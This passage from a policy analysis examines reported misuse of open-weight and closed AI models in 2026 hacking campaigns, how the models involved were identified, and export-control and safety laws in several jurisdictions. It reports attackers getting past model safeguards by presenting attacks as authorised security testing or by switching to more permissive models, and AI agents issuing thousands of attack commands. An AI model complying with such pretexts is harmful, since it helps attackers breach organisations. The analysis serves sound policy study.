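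Check Point could see inside ten of them because their owners had accidentally exposed their full databases. Chinese models were the most common, usually DeepSeek's small and cheap Flash models, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Three of the ten had American models configured. Safeguards interfered only when one operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

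### Attacks with DeepSeek and other models

The largest recorded campaign with an open-weight model began on 17 October 2026. A hacking group with links to China, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX, mainly with a DeepSeek model, to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence, nuclear and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike estimated that the group got into about 140 of the organisations in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), though it had only moderate confidence in some of these cases. It confirmed further activity inside the network at nine organisations.

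The main change was speed. CrowdStrike saw the agents issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40. A human operator still gave instructions in Chinese throughout. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a Google threat researcher calls the wave of ARTEX attacks a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and reports seeing no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

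Check Point's databases do contain something close to that. One operator gave ARTEX initial goals for stealing cryptocurrency, and the agents then exchanged 400,791 messages without further prompting. They reported 230 security findings but stole nothing, sometimes because they mistook a routine server reply for a successful theft. In the campaign that used 36 billion tokens, the agents stole more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, three of which were usable. A third operator did better and obtained over 190,000 sets of login details for a mobile game. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests roughly 6,000 usable accounts.

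Other attackers mixed open and closed models. Someone who stole data from South Korean financial institutions in the autumn relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash but also ran Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). The theft affected about 67,000 people. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes two campaigns in Asia and elsewhere that built commercial AI models into their attacks. The first used Claude Code and DeepSeek.

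Government agencies have seen the same trend. In its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, the FBI said DeepSeek's Flash models are popular among attackers because they are capable, cheap and have no noticeable safeguards when users present the work as security testing. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre called the attacks faster and cheaper but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure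 around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

In most of these cases it is unclear whether the attackers ran the weights themselves, so the cases may not show what happens when weights are public. DeepSeek also sells its models as a hosted service, and ARTEX can connect to that as easily as to a private copy. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which hints at a paid service. If Vapor Panda was a customer, its host could in principle have noticed 1,500 hacking commands an hour and closed the account. In that case, the public weights would have mattered mostly as a fallback, because the group could have moved to another host or to its own machines.

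Ding and Anderson say hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and adjust them. Those are sensible reasons to want the weights, but to find out how often attackers do either, researchers will need to record how attackers accessed a model as well as its name.

### Why closed models dominate the records

RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, observed that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. Its examples come from threat reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies monitor their own hosted models for misuse and publish some of what they find, but nobody does this for private copies of open-weight models.

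An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 campaigns with closed models and 1,000 with private copies of open-weight models. The developers of the closed models detect and publicise 10% of the campaigns on their services, and outside investigators identify the model in 1% of each kind of campaign. The public record would contain about 109 cases with closed models and 10 with open-weight ones, so closed models would account for 92% of documented cases but only half of all campaigns. Even if campaigns with private copies were three times as common as those with closed models, closed models would account for 78% of the record.

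For cases where the developer did not raise the alarm, what matters is how investigators learned which model the attackers used:

| Case | Models | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups, May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | The groups left their servers open |
| South Korean financial institutions | Mainly DeepSeek, also Claude Code and Grok | The attacker left folders of prompts and settings open |
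| Ten exposed ARTEX systems | Mostly DeepSeek and other Chinese models | The operators exposed their databases |
| Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek, and a model CrowdStrike could not identify | Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered |
| Chinese state-linked groups | Often DeepSeek, sometimes uncertain | Scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained |

(The first row comes from Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED.)

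In at least three of the five cases, investigators could identify the models only because the attackers had been careless. Victims can see from their records that commands arrived faster than a person could type them, but they can seldom tell which model wrote them. The attackers in the table are probably less skilled, or at least less careful, than those nobody has caught.

The first row also suggests that biased reporting only partly explains RUSI's observation. CrowdStrike found those four groups without relying on Anthropic, and the groups still used mostly Claude, often after claiming that the work was authorised. They probably chose Claude because it was better at the job in the summer of 2026. By October, Chinese models predominated on the servers that Check Point examined. Attackers may have switched as DeepSeek's models improved, or ARTEX may attract people who already preferred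 Chinese models, but ten servers are too few to tell.

RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use of the models becomes routine. It would also help if security companies routinely reported which model an attacker used, how they identified it, and whether the attacker ran it privately. Comparisons of misuse between open and closed models would then depend much less on who happened to be looking for it.

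### What would show that an open-weight model caused the harm

None of these incidents shows that a near-threshold open-weight model caused harm that would otherwise have been impossible. Vapor Panda had been breaking into government networks since 2021, long before it had ARTEX. The South Korean attacker also had access to two closed models. DeepSeek's Flash models are popular because they are cheap and compliant, though V4.1-Flash also did better than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test.

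To show convincingly that an open-weight model enabled an attack, investigators would first have to identify the exact model from logs or files and establish that the attackers ran it where no host could have stopped them. They would also have to show that the model carried out the step that made the attack possible, such as turning an unknown flaw into a working exploit. If the attackers already had the skill to do this, or had bought the exploit, the model only saved them time.

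Investigators could then test whether another model would have given the attackers the same help. They could replay the decisive step with the same tools and instructions, using the suspect model, older open-weight models, and closed models with their safeguards on. Open weights make this unusually practical because the version the attackers used remains available. Suppose the suspect model succeeds in six of ten attempts and the best older open-weight model succeeds in none of ten. If the two were equally able, a gap at least this large in the suspect model's favour would occur by chance in about one in 185 such comparisons. If the closed models also refused, and could not easily be prompted into complying, the attackers probably had no other way to get that help.

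The closest case on record is the operator who replaced Opus 5.5, a closed model whose safeguards got in the way, with more permissive models. But several Chinese models were available, and nobody has shown that the operator needed the strongest of them. If any of five models would have been good enough, withholding one would have made no difference.

Attack statistics could provide a different kind of evidence. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, with a few days of the month left. Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights in late August could have caused the rise, but the spread of ARTEX fits the timing at least as well. The FBI found that attackers mostly use DeepSeek's Flash models with ARTEX, which counts against GLM-5.3 as the main cause. CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognising such attacks.

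A sharper test would look for attacks that match a model's particular strengths, such as GLM-5.3's unusual skill at attacking browsers. If releasing the weights helped attackers, attacks through newly repaired browser flaws should have risen faster than other attacks after the release. The difference should have been smaller during the two weeks when only Z.ai's selected partners had access. Researchers would have to choose the type of attack and the dates in advance, because a search through enough attack statistics will find something that rose in September, whether or not the release caused it.

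Requiring that one model alone made the harm possible is also a very strict test. A model that lets an existing group attack five times as many hospitals does real damage, even if the group could have attacked any one of them without it. To measure that kind of harm, investigators would need to compare how many targets similar groups reached, and how much they spent, with and without the model.

Attempts to misuse biology are so rare that evidence of whether a model helped might have to come from a single case. Police would need to recover the model and the person's conversations with it from a private machine, which might not have saved the conversations. They would also need evidence that the person had been stuck, such as failed experiments that began to work after the model found the fault.

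## Legal limits on the release and transfer of weights

A government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so most of what it can do about an open-weight model has to happen before release. It can control the publication of the weights, the chips that train the model, or the closed models that the model's developer might copy. Most of the rules written since 2025 do not restrict published weights.

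### The American rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced a new export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries, but could still have served foreign customers through a hosted service.

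The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the export of model weights but required no licence for open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the benefits of publishing such weights "currently outweigh the risks". An American company could therefore have published a model's weights for anyone in China to download without a licence, though it would have needed one to send unpublished weights to a single firm there.

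That seems to make much more sense as protection against theft than as a way to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries, because the companies with the most capable closed models did not want to give them away. The word "currently" left room for a stricter rule if open-weight models became more dangerous.

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. There is little point in guarding a model when people can download a better one. But the exemption tied the legal baseline for marginal risk to the best open-weight model, so a single open-weight release anywhere in the world could end the control on many closed models at once.

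Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rescission also removed the export category for weights, as the Harvard Law Review notes. Nobody had to apply for a licence under the rule, so it provides no evidence of whether licensing weights would work.

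### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce again imposed controls on AI models, this time by ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign staff inside the United States, access to its closed models Mythos and Fable. Public reports said that another American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

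The order's legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it.

The order took effect at once because Anthropic controlled the servers. If Anthropic had already published the weights, people with copies would have kept using them. No one has tested whether Commerce could use the same power to stop an American company from publishing weights. Courts would probably have to decide whether publishing them is protected speech.

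### China's Announcement 48

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's rules matter more than any other country's. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue lists banned and restricted technologies separately. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The proposal would ban the export of six AI technologies and restrict the export of 17 others.

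A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which is another word for weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), core technology includes a model's weights, source code and design, as well as important intermediate versions saved during training.

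The proposed ban on attack tools would cover AI technology that writes malicious code, adapts to get past defences and automatically produces variants that avoid detection. It would apply only if the technology meets set performance thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would instead need a licence if it reached certain benchmarks. This distinction is sensible because defenders also need to find flaws.

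The draft covers biology less fully. It would ban exports of some techniques for genetically modifying pathogens, but none of the AI entries that Akin describes covers a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A model near a dangerous capability threshold in biology would need a licence only if it was large, highly ranked or trained on sensitive data.

### How the draft treats open releases

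The AI entries don't cover technology that is already public, such as through an open-source release or an academic paper, so Kimi K3's weights are exempt. Moonshot's next model of that size would need a licence, but the draft includes easier procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic authorisation. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and hosted services without a licence.

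An automatic licence would stop a dangerous release only if officials could withhold it. It would at least give them a chance to intervene, and the final rules may specify when they would. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, warns companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as already in force.

The exclusion for public technology also weakens the ban on attack tools. Public copies of ARTEX, the hacking program that its Chinese developer withdrew in October, still circulate. Even if ARTEX met the draft's thresholds, those copies would probably be exempt because they were already public. The ban could stop a developer from publishing a successor, but only if officials heard about it in time.

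One part of the announcement already has legal force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license its use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. This also applies to exports that were already under way on that date. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example.

The announcement does not specify whether posting weights online counts, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, thinks this may refer to open releases. On 22 October, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Their registrations took at most six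 days, which left little time for a thorough safety test. ChinaTalk sees the registration requirement mainly as a way for Beijing to collect information before it finalizes the rules.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Meanwhile, Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the announcement. So far the draft seems to have influenced what developers put into their models more than whether they publish them.

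The Chinese government could stop a release without new rules. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because all three were released. He thinks hacking threats to China's own interests could change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the government already watches Chinese internet users closely (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Ding and Anderson report that in early November an official at China's economic planning agency said the country intended to build security measures into AI development.

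### Which models the tests would catch

The exclusion for public technology protects both of the models below, but they show how the draft would treat similar models in future:

| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Below | Below |
| Two trillion parameters | Above, at 2.8 trillion | Below |
| World's top ten | Very likely on at least one ranking | Likely, if the ranking measures use |

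By 20 October no released Chinese model had used 10^26 operations in training, according to ChinaTalk. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth as many. One reason is that China has fewer advanced chips. Another is that many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which greatly reduces the compute needed to train them.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is an example. As its name indicates, it has 2.4 trillion weights but uses about 95 billion for each token. If Alibaba trained the model on 40 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the usual estimate of six operations per token for each weight in use would give

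6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 2.3 × 10^25 operations.

A model that used all 2.4 trillion weights for every token would need about 5.8 × 10^26 operations to train on the same text, well above the threshold. The Qwen model would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach it. A training-compute threshold can therefore miss a large and capable model because the model uses only some of its weights for each token.

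A parameter limit solves that problem but misses smaller models with dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash both did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hacking test, yet only Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk adds that a developer could build a model just under the limit. The limit would also cover harmless models, such as a huge one that only translates poetry.

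The top-ten test could cover GLM-5.3 or V4.1-Flash if either ranked in the top ten for hacking, but it is so broad that it could cover almost any successful model. The draft counts rankings for overall performance, specialised abilities, number of requests worldwide, training efficiency and safety, and does not name an organisation to do the ranking. A weak chatbot might need a licence because it is popular, as might a model ranked among the ten safest in the world.

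A ranking also doesn't measure absolute ability. There is always a top ten, even when none of its models is dangerous, and the model ranked eleventh may be dangerous too. A model that falls from tenth to fifteenth place before its export is still just as useful to an attacker.

The size and rank criteria make more sense if their main purpose is commercial. ChinaTalk reads the entries on large models as chiefly a way to protect intellectual property, and size and rank are reasonable signs of a model's value. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). For that purpose, size would work better as a reason to test a model than to license it. Developers know a model's size and planned computing before training starts, so a government could use those figures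 to decide which models to test and then base its licensing decision on the results. It would still need some way to pick out small models like V4.1-Flash.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act comes closer to that approach. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that the largest Chinese models have crossed. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. These provisions allow errors in either direction to be corrected, but only if someone notices them.

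Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must reduce any risks that emerge, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, including as a download.

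Developers do not need approval before releasing a model in the EU. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For open weights, a recall could remove the official download and require European businesses to stop selling products built on the model, but private copies would remain. The threat of a fine is therefore more useful than the power of recall, because it can influence a developer before release, though it is weakest against foreign developers with little business in Europe.

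Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to protect their models against theft, but this promise, like the American rule of 2025, does not cover a model weaker than one that anyone can download. Each strong open-weight release can therefore exempt more closed models from the promise.

California's SB 53 applies to both open and closed models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and decide on precautions. They must also publish a report with each new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the state cannot block a release.

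Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Because only non-AI sources count, a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an earlier open-weight model would have given it.

The weakness of SB 53 is its threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which excludes all the Chinese models released by October as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is also less than a third of the EU's threshold, so by this measure neither law would have obliged OpenAI to run its malicious fine-tuning tests.

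### Bills in the US Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

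Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on 19 November. It would place outside assessors on site at any company that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous three years. If a company did not correct a serious weakness, Commerce could, after a hearing, order it to act, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). States could keep laws that were at least as protective. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

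These assessments are more useful for open weights than incident reports because they could reveal a dangerous model before release. But the $5 billion threshold is based on the size of the company. The chip time for gpt-oss-120b would cost a few million dollars at ordinary rental prices, so a much smaller company could train and publish a similar model without being assessed.

Other proposals concern the use of Chinese models inside the United States. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two House committee chairmen recommended banning them from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. A general ban would be much harder. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects it could conflict with constitutional protection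 for speech because the models are freely available online.

A ban on government use may protect agencies from hidden flaws in a model or in the code it writes, but it does not stop a hacker in another country from downloading and using the same model. The China AI Power Report Act, a proposal in Congress, is more relevant to that problem. It would require a yearly assessment of China's AI abilities, including its models. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that the assessment would be public but could have a classified annex. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months, so a yearly report would often be out of date.

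### Should open weights face the same rules?

More than 70 companies signed a July 2026 letter asking governments not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic has called for open and closed models to go through the same safety review. These positions are compatible as long as models pass the review, so the dispute is about what happens to a model that fails.

If open-weight and closed models faced the same review, failing it would restrict open-weight developers more. The developer of a closed model that failed could add monitoring and then release it, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to weaken it or keep the weights private. This would help Anthropic, which sells only closed models, but the difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk. The confidential American testing framework instead exempts open-weight models.

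The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to singling out open weights. It argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones, and that the larger danger is a government that decides how the industry develops. In its view, restrictions would reduce competition and take away cheap, adaptable tools, and could let officials interfere with access to information.

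Those costs are real and a good reason to leave the great majority of open-weight models alone. But Cato doesn't address the fact that a release can't be recalled. It also cites evidence that open models perform at more than 90% of the level of closed ones. This suggests that open models are useful, but it also means that they will approach dangerous thresholds soon after closed models do.

American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting it if the companies promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

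This would add an outside test before release, which neither the EU nor California requires. But a published schedule creates pressure to finish on time, and a model near a threshold may need more time. The models would also have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, a range the Manhattan Institute admits is narrow. If the best Chinese models are already over a threshold in hacking, there may be no model that meets both conditions in that field unless developers can remove hacking ability and keep the rest. The exchange would work better if a company kept its antitrust protection when it withheld a model that had failed the evaluation.

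### Model-sharing sites, hosts, chips and copying

Governments can also act on the businesses that a developer or a misuser depends on.

| Point of control | What it can stop before release | What it can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites | A site can refuse or delay an upload | Delete or label copies on that site |
| Cloud hosts | Very little | Watch, limit and ban customers who use the model there |
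| Chips | Slow down training or limit its scale | Make the largest models harder to run |
| Copying from closed models | Deny a developer useful training material | Punish the developer, and perhaps deter the next attempt |

A large model-sharing site could delay a leading developer's upload for a few days while testers examined the model. This works only if the developer cooperates, since it could instead use another site or its own servers. Restricting downloads to approved people is also unreliable. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. After release, a site can delete versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, which makes them harder for casual misusers to find.

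Few people can run the largest models themselves, so even after release, a law could require cloud hosts to check customers and look for signs of attacks. But anyone with suitable servers can become a host. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer public weights, and competition drives their prices towards the cost of computing. Checks add to a host's costs, so customers who wanted to avoid them would find a cheaper host without them. China's draft treats a Chinese company's deployment of a restricted model abroad as an export, but it doesn't cover an American host that downloads public weights, because that host isn't exporting anything from China.

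Chip controls are far more effective before a model's weights are released than after. At the rate assumed above for an H100, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations takes about 6,400 chips for 90 days, whereas holding the published files of Kimi K3 in memory takes only 20 chips. A government might notice a company acquiring thousands of advanced chips, but it is unlikely to be able to keep 20 away from a criminal group that can rent them.

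Even before a model is released, chip controls work only if they are tight. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Less than 1% of that number would be enough for the training run described above. Under a Commerce rule in force since 19 November, some overseas data centres may also need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff. The House has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce license remote use of controlled chips. Neither measure depends on what the resulting model can do, so both slow medical research as well as the development of hacking skills.

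Copying a closed model, which the industry calls distillation, means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Developers of closed models can look for suspicious accounts and ban them. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A House bill from that month would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctions against them.

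It is hard to say how much open-weight models depend on copying other models' answers. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot would have had a few weeks at most to use the answers, which is enough to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one. If that is typical, stopping copying would delay strong open-weight models but not prevent them. Sanctions imposed after the weights are published can hurt the company, but they don't remove what the model learned from the copied answers.
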